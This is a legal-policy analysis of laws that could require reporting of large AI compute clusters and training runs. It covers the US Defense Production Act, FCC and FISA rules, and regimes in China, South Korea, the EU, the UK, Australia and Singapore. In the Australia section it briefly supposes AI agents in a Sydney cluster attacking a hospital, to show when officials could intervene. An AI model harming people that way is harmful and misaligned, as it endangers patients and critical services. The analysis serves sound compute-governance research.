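Section 705, in Title VII of the Defense Production Act, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate" for enforcing or administering the Act, but the statute leaves that judgement to him. The section also expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. On its face,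 the power to inspect premises would let officials enter a server hall and count the chips.

Officials have used section 705 much more modestly than that. A 2012 executive order gave the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS, and BIS has mostly used it to send questionnaires to industries that matter to the military. Bullock and colleagues mention a study of information technology supply chains that ended in February 2022. BIS had last studied the AI industry in 1994.

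### What Executive Order 14110 required

Under Biden's Executive Order 14110, companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models" had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the models' weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Dual-use foundation models are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons.

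The order separately required any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. This duty applied whether or not the holder made models, so it covered cloud companies as well as developers with their own clusters.

On January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use models. When Bullock and colleagues were writing in July 2024, the Commerce Department had mentioned the reporting on social media but had published no details.

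BIS could send the survey, like an "is informed" letter, only to companies it already knew about. To get information from others, it needed a general rule requiring them to report.

### The rule BIS proposed in September 2024

BIS published a proposed rule that September. According to its text in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to report if it did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

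- conduct a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, with its machines linked by data center networking faster than 300 gigabits per second

The networking test would exclude many ordinary data centers, whose servers may have a lot of total computing power but can't exchange results fast enough to train one large model. The machines would only have to be "transitively connected", so if one had a fast link to a second, and the second to a third, all three would belong to the same cluster. The definition doesn't require the machines to be in one building, so an owner couldn't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between neighboring halls that still had fast links between them.

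BIS would also count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and would exclude "sparsity" from a cluster's speed. Sparsity is a shortcut in which chips skip some of the zeros in a calculation, and it can double the speeds that manufacturers advertise. But BIS did not specify a number format, so its threshold has the same ambiguity as SB 1047's. The words "for AI training" might narrow the choice, though not to a single format.

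The definition of training covered both pretraining and the later stages in which developers refine a model, which partly addresses Caputo's worry that progress is moving away from pretraining. It didn't cover the computation a finished model uses to reason before it answers. For models trained mainly on biological data, BIS planned a separate survey with a threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general one.

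Companies would have had to email BIS every quarter, by the 15th of January, April, July and October. For example, a developer that decided in March to switch on a new cluster in September would have had to tell BIS by April 15. BIS would then have sent questions, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete any answer BIS found incomplete, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

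Asking about plans was important because a large training run can now take only days. If companies had to report only what they had already done, BIS might not have heard about a run until the model was finished. Even under the proposed rule, a developer that decided on a run in late April and completed it in May wouldn't have had to report it until July 15.

After reporting, a company would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. It could then have stopped until it started another large run or obtained another large cluster. BIS might therefore have heard nothing for years from a company that kept using an old cluster for smaller jobs.

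BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all of them were well-resourced technology companies. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one employee's time.

The number of companies would probably be higher today. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI has counted average nearly 160 megawatts, and a site of that size filled with Rubin chips would have more than twice the computing power needed to pass the cluster threshold. BIS had said it would update the thresholds as the technology advanced.

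BIS would have kept the reports confidential, because section 705 forbids the government to disclose such information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. Companies would have been more willing to answer frankly, but outside researchers couldn't have compared the answers with satellite images, so BIS would have had to do that itself.

### What the reports would have shown

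The order required companies to report the location and computing power of each cluster, but neither appears on the proposed rule's list of topics for BIS's follow-up questions. The list covers training activities, model weights, red-team results and other matters of safety or national security. BIS could have added questions, and would almost certainly have asked where a cluster was. But most of the required questions would have been irrelevant to a cloud company with no models of its own, and the rule didn't specifically require such a company to name the customers using its chips.

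The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches), and individuals in the United States. The table shows how it would have applied to some current examples, assuming each cluster and training run is above the threshold.

| Situation | Who reports the cluster | Who reports the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Meta trains a model at its own Prometheus site | Meta | Meta |
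| Anthropic trains a model at Amazon's New Carlisle campus | Amazon | Anthropic |
| A US company trains a model on its own chips in a colocation building | The tenant, but probably not the building's operator | The tenant |
| An Indian company rents a cluster in Ohio from an American cloud company | The cloud company | Nobody |
| An Indian company rents a cluster in Johor from an American company's Malaysian subsidiary | Nobody | Nobody |

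The New Carlisle case is the most favourable for a monitor because BIS could compare reports from separate companies. If Amazon had reported a large new cluster and nobody had reported a large run, BIS could have asked Amazon who was using the chips. The separate proposal for cloud companies to report foreign customers would have covered the Indian company in Ohio.

Meta would have been the only source for both reports on Prometheus. BIS could have compared Meta's description of the site with satellite images, permits and NVIDIA's sales records, but it would have had no similar way to check the description of the training run. Even so, the reports would have given BIS some information that customer checks can't provide about a developer that owns its cluster.

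Under section 705, anyone who willfully refuses to provide information can face up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine would be trivial for a company the size of Meta, but its executives would probably take the risk of prison seriously.

### Can the government use section 705 this way?

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. No final rule appears to have followed, and the quarterly reports never began. BIS still had the answers to its January 2024 survey, but they were already a year old.

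The revocation also left a legal dispute unresolved. Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups had questioned whether the Act allowed the reporting requirements. Nobody had sued by the time Bullock and colleagues wrote.

Some critics argued that the Act concerns production, not restriction, and others argued that AI didn't present a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues call both arguments "legally dubious", and the text of section 705 supports their view. A company can report a cluster and go on building and using it, so a reporting duty restricts very little. Section 705 also doesn't require an emergency. A bill to renew the Act would let the government put its own orders first only during declared emergencies and disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress would have no reason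 to add that condition if the whole Act already depended on an emergency.

A better argument against the order is that it demanded reports on an "ongoing basis". BIS's earlier surveys had each covered an industry at a single point in time, but these reports had no end date. Bullock and colleagues concede that this was unusual and that such an aggressive peacetime use of section 705 raises troubling questions about executive overreach. They note that President George H.W. Bush objected in 1992 even to ordinary peacetime surveys, which he said would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers.

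Bush's remark doesn't bind a court, and past practice doesn't settle what the statute permits. Section 705 lets the president require "reports" and "the keeping of such records", and doesn't expressly limit him to doing so once. BIS could also justify regular updates by pointing to how quickly the largest clusters grow.

The government would still have to connect the information to the national defense. BIS argued that manufacturers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so it needed to know how many American companies could build advanced models and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military products. Inside Government Contracts, a legal blog, pointed out that officials might also use the answers to find AI products to buy.

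This explanation works well for clusters, because computing capacity is an industrial resource and counting it is much like counting shipyards. It works less well for tests of whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon. BIS argued that the defense industry had to prepare for enemies who used such models, but a judge might have suspected that Biden's main concern was the safety of the models themselves. A president who asked only about clusters would have a stronger case than Biden did.

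The complaint about restriction would have much more force against Title I, which purports to let the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. Bullock and colleagues describe how the president might use this power to create a limited licensing system, either by allocating scarce chips only to companies that met BIS's conditions, which might include reporting their clusters, or by ordering other companies to put different work ahead of frontier models. They consider this unlikely, because no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used its separate power to put certain contracts first, and it did so to speed up the production of masks and ventilators, not to stop anyone from making something. The House text of the renewal bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would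 also stop a president from using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year, with a possible 180-day extension.

### A series of short renewals

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. Congress missed the September 30, 2025 deadline, and the Act lapsed. In November, a new law extended it to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December 2025, the annual defense bill extended it to September 30, 2026.

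Trump signed the latest extension on September 2, 2026, as part of a temporary spending law, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) changes only the Act's expiry date, to December 11, 2026. In early December, section 705 was therefore still in force with its powers unchanged, but it would expire within days unless Congress extended it again.

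Congress could renew the Defense Production Act (DPA) in several ways. The DPA Modernization Act would extend it to September 30, 2031. A House committee approved that bill 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by August. Representative French Hill of Arkansas offered an amendment to the House's annual defense bill that would also extend the DPA to 2031, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defense bill's future uncertain in mid-November, though congressional leaders have since agreed on its chip provisions. Another short extension is possible. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) suggests that Congress might pass another temporary spending law lasting until January or March 2027.

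These gaps would cause problems for any system of regular reports. If the 2024 rule had been in force, a notification would have been due on October 15, 2025, during the lapse, and a company could have argued that it didn't have to send it. If the Act lapses on December 11, the notification due on January 15, 2027 could face the same problem. The last long lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991.

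### Could a president reissue the rule?

As long as the Act is in force, a president could restore the reporting duty without asking Congress. Trump's revocation removed Biden's instructions to BIS but didn't change section 705. The 2012 order that delegated the power was also still in use in August 2026, when the Congressional Research Service described how agencies act under it.

BIS probably couldn't just finalize the old proposal, because the proposal cites the revoked order as one of its legal bases and the public comment period closed in October 2024. A new proposal would be safer, though slower. If the president wanted information quickly, BIS could send another survey, as it did in January 2024, or issue subpoenas. Neither would get information from a company that BIS hadn't identified.

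A new rule could also correct the old one's omissions. BIS could specify the number format and require each owner to report a cluster's location and the types and number of its chips. It could ask cloud companies to name their largest customers and state how many chip-hours each used. Section 705 applies to "any person" and doesn't require a foreign interest, so these questions could cover the American customers that IEEPA leaves out.

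BIS would need to explain why customers' names matter to the defense industry, which is harder than explaining why chip counts do. Its industrial surveys already ask about supply chains, which gives it some precedent. If a military supplier's AI model runs on another company's chips, the government has an ordinary defense reason to want to know.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than the law. Trump revoked the original order and has preferred voluntary arrangements with AI companies. But he invoked the Defense Production Act in March 2025 to increase mineral production and in April 2026 to support energy projects. A survey of the nation's AI computing capacity would fit his use of the Act better if he presented it as industrial planning rather than AI safety.

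Section 708 of the Act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to support the national defense, and it gives the companies a defense against antitrust lawsuits over what they do under those agreements. It is one of the few provisions that don't expire with the rest of the Act. Cloud companies could use such an agreement to share information about large customers, which would help them notice a developer that divided a training run between several providers. Egan and Heim had worried that antitrust law might prevent this sharing. However, the agreement would bind only the companies that joined it, so a developer that wanted to avoid detection could rent from a company that hadn't joined.

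## Telecommunications law

The main US telecommunications statute has been in force since 1934 and has no expiry date, unlike the Defense Production Act, which keeps lapsing. It gives the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio, satellite and cable companies, standing power to license carriers and demand reports from them. Every large data center needs fiber-optic lines to the outside world, but most of this law applies to companies that carry other people's messages, and a data center mainly stores and processes data.

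### Carrying a message and changing it

The Communications Act defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". A company that offers this to the public for a fee is a common carrier, which must serve all customers on reasonable terms. The Act separately defines an information service as one that offers a way of "storing, transforming, processing" or retrieving information over telecommunications lines. A company is a common carrier only for the telecommunications part of its business.

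These definitions date from 1996, but the distinction is older. In 1966 the FCC opened an inquiry into computers that customers reached over telephone lines, and in 1980 it decided to regulate plain transmission and leave computer processing mostly alone. The gap that a monitor finds today is deliberate. The FCC reasoned that computing was competitive, so customers didn't need the protection they needed from a telephone monopoly.

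AI computing counts as processing on almost any reading, because a chatbot's answer differs in form or content from the user's question. The carrier that delivers the question to New Carlisle provides telecommunications, but Amazon doesn't do so by running the chips that answer it. Regulating a telephone company's lines also doesn't give the FCC power over the same company's rented servers.

Courts have recently narrowed the category of carrier further. In January 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules because it considered even home broadband an information service. The court gave the FCC's interpretation no special weight, since the Supreme Court had ended that kind of deference in 2024. If connecting a house to the internet isn't a telecommunications service, renting out an AI cluster is very unlikely to be one.

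### What the FCC can find out

Under section 214 of the Act, a carrier needs the FCC's permission to build or operate an interstate line. In *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), a proposal from April 30, the FCC accepts that section 214 generally covers only common carriers. The agency also currently interprets the section to exclude most services and facilities that use internet protocol.

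Even if a court disagreed, a monitor would gain little. In 1999 the FCC gave all domestic carriers blanket permission to operate, so a data center that became a carrier would be licensed automatically, without filing an application.

The April proposal would end blanket permission for companies on the FCC's Covered List, which names suppliers that US security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The list includes the US subsidiaries of China Telecom and China Unicom. A listed company could still apply individually, and the FCC suggests using the form for international licenses. The applicant would then have to name everyone who owns at least 10% of it and answer questions from Team Telecom, a group of agencies that reviews foreign ownership. The FCC also asked whether to extend the exclusion to any company that a foreign adversary controls.

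In the proposal, the FCC asks whether it should forbid carriers to connect with data centers that listed companies own or operate. This avoids the carrier problem by regulating the company that supplies the line. A carrier would have to find out who runs each building it connects to, much as the November export rule makes chip suppliers ask about a data center's customers. The FCC also asks whether other carriers currently connect with the listed companies, which suggests that it doesn't have a good record of these connections. But the ban would help the FCC identify only a few Chinese-run sites. It wouldn't reveal what the servers inside were doing, and it wouldn't apply to an American developer.

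Another FCC rule, in effect since June 9, 2026, requires many holders of FCC licenses and authorizations to determine whether a foreign adversary owns or controls them and, if so, to disclose the details, according to Marashlian (2026). The rule doesn't apply to data center companies without an FCC authorization. Amazon has an authorization for its satellite internet network, but a form about who controls Amazon wouldn't describe the New Carlisle cluster.

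Some data centers contain the equipment at the end of an undersea cable, which brings them closer to the FCC's jurisdiction. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a plan to license the owners of this equipment automatically. The owners would have to report their circuit capacity every year and maintain cybersecurity and physical security plans. But circuit capacity is the amount of data that can cross the ocean, and a building with a large cable connection may contain no AI chips.

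The FCC also regulates hardware. Nearly every product that emits radio energy needs FCC authorization, even if the emissions are unintentional, as Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) explains. Servers emit some, so this is one FCC requirement that AI hardware can't easily avoid. But the authorization covers a product design, so once a server model complies, the manufacturer can sell any number of units to any American buyer without telling the FCC.

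A planned import ban would have the same limitation. In August 2026, the FCC was working on a ban on new Chinese optical transceivers, which send data over fiber inside data centers, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *US drafting ban on Chinese data centre networking devices, says report*. Officials hoped to publish the ban by the end of the year but could still change or drop it. To enforce it, the FCC would need to know which transceiver models came from China, but not which clusters used them.

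The FCC could probably learn more by questioning the carriers it already regulates. In 2012 it required carriers to list the locations they served as part of a large survey of business lines. A similar survey of very high-capacity lines might reveal data centers that Epoch AI hasn't found. It would miss sites that use a cloud company's own fiber. It also wouldn't directly measure computing power, because the fast network that links chips for training stays inside the site.

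### The 1994 wiretap law

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) requires carriers to build their networks so that police with legal authority can intercept a particular customer's communications. Congress passed it in 1994 because digital telephone equipment was making wiretaps harder. The Chinese intrusion that Ball cited involved the access that CALEA requires.

CALEA defines a carrier somewhat more broadly than the Communications Act does. Its definition lets the FCC add providers of a transmission or switching service that replaces a substantial part of local telephone service. In 2005 the FCC used this provision to add broadband providers and internet telephone companies that connect to the ordinary telephone network, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2006.

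The same reasoning wouldn't apply to an AI cluster, because a cluster doesn't replace a local telephone line. CALEA also exempts information services, which it expressly defines to include services that let customers store and retrieve files. A separate exemption covers equipment that supports private networks, such as the network connecting the chips in a cluster. A data center operator that also sells internet access may have to make that access ready for wiretaps, but the duty doesn't extend to its servers.

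Even if Congress removed these exemptions, a monitor would learn very little. CALEA requires a company to be able to deliver a particular suspect's communications when the authorities ask, but not to report regularly on its equipment or customers.

### Could a president seize an AI cluster?

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act might seem to avoid the problem of who counts as a carrier. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, a president may close or take control of radio stations or any "device" that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz. Computers constantly emit weak radiation in this range, and Bullock and colleagues think "device" could arguably cover most of the computers, servers and data centers used to make and run AI models.

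But the device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added this language in 1951, when officials feared that enemy bombers would find American cities by following radio signals. A server isn't a navigational aid in that sense, because its stray emissions are far too weak to guide an aircraft from five miles away. The government could argue instead that a data center is a navigational aid if it runs an AI system that can help someone navigate. Bullock and colleagues mention this argument but doubt the government would use it, since nobody knows whether a court would accept it. The reading would be strained, because it would also let a president seize any computer that gives driving directions.

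Bullock and colleagues also write that section 606(c) has never been used. Franklin Roosevelt did invoke section 606 in December 1941 to let officials control or close radio stations, but that was ten years before Congress added devices to the section. Section 606(d) covers facilities for wire communication, which might better describe a data center's fiber connections, but it requires a war or the threat of one.

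Neither provision requires anyone to report a cluster, so a president would already have to know where a data center was to close it. Officials who took over the site could count its chips, but an administration willing to do that could get the same count from a questionnaire under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, as long as that Act was in force.

### The 2024 change to Section 702

Congress has written one surveillance law that covers companies merely because they have access to the equipment. That law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), let intelligence agencies compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approved the general procedures once a year, and the agencies didn't need a separate order for each target.

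Until 2024, the government could compel telecommunications carriers, email and cloud companies, and any other "communication service provider" with access to communications. One company refused an order, arguing that it was none of these. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court agreed in 2022, as did its review court in 2023, which added that any change to the definition was up to Congress. The public versions of the opinions leave out what the company does, but the New York Times reported in April 2024 that the dispute concerned a data center for cloud computing.

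Congress amended the definition that month to add any service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, but exempted hotels, homes, restaurants and community facilities. Critics warned that it could apply to office landlords and cleaning companies. The Justice Department promised to apply the new definition only to the kind of company in the court case. The Senate Intelligence Committee later approved a narrower definition, but Congress didn't enact it.

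The new wording clearly covers data center operators. Cloud companies were already covered, so the change mattered most for colocation companies that have physical access to servers but no accounts on them. These companies are covered because their tenants' machines can store and transmit communications. A cluster built only for training would probably qualify too, because federal law defines an electronic communication as almost any transfer of data.

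The government may use this access only to target foreigners whom it reasonably believes to be abroad, and only to acquire foreign intelligence. If an engineer at a Chinese AI company keeps his email on a server in Virginia, an agency could collect the email, which might mention a training run. It could also make the data center help it reach the right machine. But Section 702 is for collecting communications, so the agency couldn't use it to demand a count of chips or training runs from every operator. It also couldn't target Meta's American engineers, and anything it did collect would be classified.

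The authority has also formally ended. After two short extensions in April 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), its automatic repeal took effect on June 12. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders and directives already issued continue until they expire. The surveillance court reportedly approved a new year of collection in March, so existing orders last until March 17, 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, notes that a company with a valid directive must still obey it or face fines of at least $250,000 a day. It is less clear whether the government could now send a directive to a data center that had never received one.

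The House voted in April to extend the law to 2029, but in June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill. In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described an effort to do so through the annual defense bill. As of November 18, it was still unsettled whether the defense bill would include the restoration, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

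The terms of any renewal matter for data centers. One House bill would restore Section 702 unchanged, including the 2024 definition, while a Senate bill would narrow the definition and require warrants for searches of Americans' data, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally have to justify each target to a judge and get a separate court order after March. Such an order can already direct a "landlord" or "custodian" to help, so it could still reach a data center operator.

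### China licenses the data center business

Other countries have put data centers inside telecommunications law. China's Telecommunications Regulations, first issued in 2000, require a license for "value-added telecommunications services", and the official catalogue of these services includes the "internet data center" business. This category covers companies that house and maintain customers' servers and companies that rent out their own servers or storage. Since the catalogue's 2015 edition, it has also covered cloud services, under the name "internet resource collaboration". Colocation and cloud companies in China therefore need a license that they would not need in the United States.

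An applicant for a license must show the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, or one of its provincial offices, that it has enough capital, staff and facilities. Under the ministry's 2017 licensing rules, license holders also file an annual report on their business, network construction, service quality and information security. The ministry has separately required data center companies to keep records of their server rooms, network addresses and connected websites, mainly so that officials can trace and block illegal content.

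The authorities can confiscate the illegal earnings of a company that operates without a license, fine it three to five times that amount, and shut it down in serious cases. Licensing also keeps most foreign companies out of the business, although a 2024 pilot program allows full foreign ownership in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen.

The regulator should know who sells data center services, where they operate and who many of their customers are. The general licensing rules don't require a company to list its AI chips or report how much computing each customer uses. The ministry clearly wants to know the country's total capacity, since a 2023 plan set a target of more than 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s by 2025, but that industrial target is not a license condition. The license is for businesses that serve customers, so a developer doesn't need one to use its own building only for its own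 models.

### South Korea's rules after the Pangyo fire

On October 15, 2022, a battery fire shut down a data center in Pangyo, south of Seoul. The site housed servers for Kakao, whose messaging app most South Koreans use, and the company took more than five days to restore all its services. South Korea already required major telephone and broadcasting companies to prepare for disasters, but the requirement didn't apply to companies like Kakao or to the data center's operator.

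The National Assembly amended three laws that December, and the changes took effect in July 2023. Under the Framework Act on Broadcasting Communications Development, large data center operators and the largest online services must now submit disaster management plans to the science ministry. The implementing decree sets the data center threshold at 40 megawatts of power capacity or 22,500 square metres of server-room floor, and covers only operators above a minimum revenue.

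That threshold happens to suit monitoring quite well. By NVIDIA's ratio, a 40-megawatt site could hold about 16,000 Rubin chips. At 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, they would complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 45 days. A much smaller site could still train a frontier model but would need several months.

Unlike the Chinese license, the amended network law covers companies that run large data centers for their own online services, as well as those that run them for others. Both must take protective measures. If a disaster or technical failure interrupts service for long enough, the operator must report the cause and its recovery plans to the ministry. Officials can also check whether an operator has taken the required measures and order it to correct any failures.

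These rules let the ministry learn who operates a large site, how much power it can draw, how it protects its batteries and what went wrong in an outage. They give the ministry no reason to ask which AI chips the site contains or which customer is training a model. The public might not notice if a cluster used only for training failed for a week. Such a cluster might also fall outside the network law, because its owner could argue that it provides no online service.

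### What legislators would have to add

South Korea and China would need much smaller changes than the United States, because their regulators already deal with data centers.

| Law | Data centers it reaches now | What legislators would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| US Communications Act | None as such, only carriers and holders of FCC authorizations | A new class of regulated company, and every question about chips and customers |
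| China's data center license | Those that serve outside customers | Clusters that developers keep for themselves, chip counts, chip-hours per customer |
| South Korea's disaster rules | Large ones, including many that companies run for their own services | Clusters used only for training, chip counts, chip-hours per customer |

South Korea could begin by asking for chip types and numbers in the disaster plan. The ministry could compare these with the site's power capacity, as Malaysian officials could under their announced plan. But each customer's chip-hours have little to do with fire safety, so the National Assembly would probably have to give the law a second purpose before the ministry could ask for them.

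In the United States, the FCC couldn't make this change by classifying data centers as carriers. Congress would have to write a definition that doesn't depend on whether a company carries messages, as it did for Section 702 in 2024. Access to equipment would be a poor test on its own, because it would cover people who know nothing about the servers. A better law would set a minimum size in FLOP/s and require the same reports on chips, large customers and training runs that BIS could seek under the Defense Production Act.

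Telecommunications law has an advantage over surveillance law here because these are records of quantity. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) separates such measurements from demands for customers' data, which raise much harder questions about searches and encryption backdoors. Congress would still have to choose an agency to receive the reports. The FCC has experience with licenses and network outages but has never had to judge whether a company's account of a training run is plausible.

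## Critical infrastructure and cybersecurity law

Security regulators in several countries already deal directly with data centers because they class them as critical infrastructure, meaning systems that a country can't do without for long, such as power stations, water supplies and hospitals. Governments have added data centers because so many other services now depend on them. When data centers serving a London hospital trust overheated in July 2022, the failure disrupted patient care and cost the trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending. The UK government uses the case to argue for regulation in a factsheet, where it also reports that 62% of large British businesses rely on data center services.

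Critical infrastructure laws usually require operators to register with an authority, protect their systems to a set standard, report serious incidents within hours or days, and answer a regulator's questions or admit its inspectors. Anyone trying to monitor AI clusters would want operators to have all of these duties. But legislators created them to protect facilities from outside harm and keep them running, and a cluster could be secure and reliable while a developer used it to train a dangerous model.

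The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction. As Osborne Clarke's *How should data centre operators manage artificial intelligence compliance risk* (2025) explains, the Act's rules on critical infrastructure apply to AI that helps run a data center, such as a system that controls fire alarms or water pressure. They don't apply to the models that customers train there.

### The EU's NIS2 Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, applies to cloud and data center companies that have at least 50 employees or finances above certain limits, regardless of the size of their clusters. As with any EU directive, companies' duties come from the national laws that carry it out. Governments had until October 2024 to pass those laws, and many were late.

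The preamble to NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, excludes in-house data centers, which a company owns and operates for its own purposes, from the definition of a data center service. Customer checks have a similar gap, but the gap may be narrower under NIS2 because a company the directive covers for any reason must secure all the systems it uses for its operations. Meta runs social networks, which NIS2 covers, and a developer that sells access to its models online probably counts as a cloud provider. If either ran a training cluster in Europe, the security duty would arguably apply to the cluster even though running it in-house wouldn't count as a data center service. NIS2 also covers organizations that mainly do applied research for commercial use, which might include a developer with nothing to sell yet.

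The register would be of little use to a monitor. A covered company must give its national authority its name, the addresses of its offices and other legal establishments, its contact details, the EU countries it serves and its IP ranges. The authority passes everything except the IP ranges to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Companies don't have to list their server halls, power capacity or chips, although separate energy rules require some reporting about the same buildings.

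An inspector could learn much more. Companies must manage their assets securely, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) suggests that a full inventory could give each asset's type, owner and location. For a cluster, this would come close to a list of every server. Authorities can inspect larger companies' sites, including through random checks, and can order independent security audits. An official could take the inventory into a server hall and check the number of servers against it.

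The official would need a reason connected with cybersecurity. An authority that requests documents must need them for its supervisory work, state its purpose, and specify what it wants. Authorities may exchange confidential business information only where they need it to apply the directive.

The inspector might also come from a different country, because cloud and data center companies answer mainly to the member state where they make their cybersecurity decisions. If Nscale, the British owner of the Start Campus site at Sines, managed its European security from another EU country, that country would supervise it. Portuguese officials could take measures at Sines if the other country asked for their help.

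A company must report an incident that seriously affects its own services. For a data center, this includes a complete outage, more than an hour of reduced service or an intruder gaining physical access. A cloud provider must report a total outage of more than 30 minutes. Both must report an incident that could directly cost them more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

The European Commission also counts an incident as significant if it could kill someone. But NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services. A developer could train a model able to help terrorists design a biological weapon without causing an incident, because the training would run as intended.

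For the bigger companies, each country must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the security or reporting rules. If milder measures fail, authorities can seek to temporarily bar the chief executive from management duties.

### The UK's power threshold

The UK government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside water and energy. Designation gave operators more government support during emergencies but imposed no new legal duties. Those would come from the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), which classes data centers as essential services.

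The bill as introduced covers data centers with at least 1 megawatt of capacity for computing equipment, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the data center only for itself. By NVIDIA's ratio, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 4,000 Rubin chips, which would take around six months to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run at 40% utilisation. The bill would therefore cover any British site that could train a frontier model quickly, including one that a developer kept for itself. It would also cover clusters used only for training, because the test is electrical capacity.

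Travers Smith's *Too Big to Ignore* says that operators above the thresholds would have to notify Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and give it a set list of information. Ofcom would then know which large sites existed and who ran them. It could also demand information and inspect premises, using powers that British law already gives security regulators. The most serious violations could bring fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

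An operator would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The operator would also have to alert customers who might be affected.

The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* states that the aim is to strengthen defenses against cyberattacks and protect the services people rely on every day. Ofcom could reasonably ask how an operator protects its AI chips and might need to know roughly how many there are, but it would have trouble explaining why it needed to know what a customer was training.

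In any case, Ofcom can't ask yet. The House of Commons finished with the bill in June 2026 and sent it to the House of Lords, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). The bill was still not law on September 10, when the law firm Gowling WLG updated its guidance, *Regulating data centres*. The firm expected final approval later in 2026, but ministers would then need further legislation to bring the duties into effect.

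### Australia's power to intervene

Whether Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers a data center depends on the center's customers. A facility counts as critical if it mainly stores or processes data for Australian governments, or important data for companies that run other critical infrastructure. A cluster that one AI developer rents would usually fall outside the definition, however large it was.

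In Australia, operators of critical facilities must tell the home affairs department where each facility is, who runs it and who controls it. The department keeps this information in a secret register. If a cyber incident seriously disrupts essential services, the operator has 12 hours to report it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. It has 72 hours to report a less serious incident. A company that fails to report faces a fine of less than A$100,000, far below the maximum under NIS2.

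The Act's other powers are much stronger. The government can name the most important facilities "systems of national significance" and require regular technical reports on how their computers are operating. If an operator can't produce the reports, officials can make it install software that sends the information to the Signals Directorate. The information can't be personal, and it must help officials decide whether to use their powers under the Act. Records of how heavily a cluster's chips are being used would probably qualify. These powers are closer to continuous monitoring than anything in NIS2 or the UK bill, but they apply only to facilities that already count as critical.

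In Australia, a minister can authorise officials to demand information or order a company to act during a serious incident. As a last resort, the Australian Signals Directorate can change or disconnect the computers itself. These powers apply only if the incident affects critical infrastructure and creates a material risk of serious harm to the country's stability, defence or security.

The government can give these orders to the victim and to other companies in the same broad sectors, one of which is commercial data processing. If AI agents in a Sydney cluster attacked a hospital, the government could apparently order the cluster's operator to say what was running or to stop it, even if the cluster wasn't on the register. The Act therefore lets officials ask about dangerous computing only when it affects something the Act protects.

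### What Singapore does differently

Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018 defines a cybersecurity incident to include unlawful activity carried out "on or through" one computer that harms the security of another, so the computer that launches an attack is part of the incident. When officials learn of an incident, they can question people and demand records, whether or not the computers involved are critical infrastructure. In serious cases they can also enter premises, examine computers and order the owner to fix the problem.

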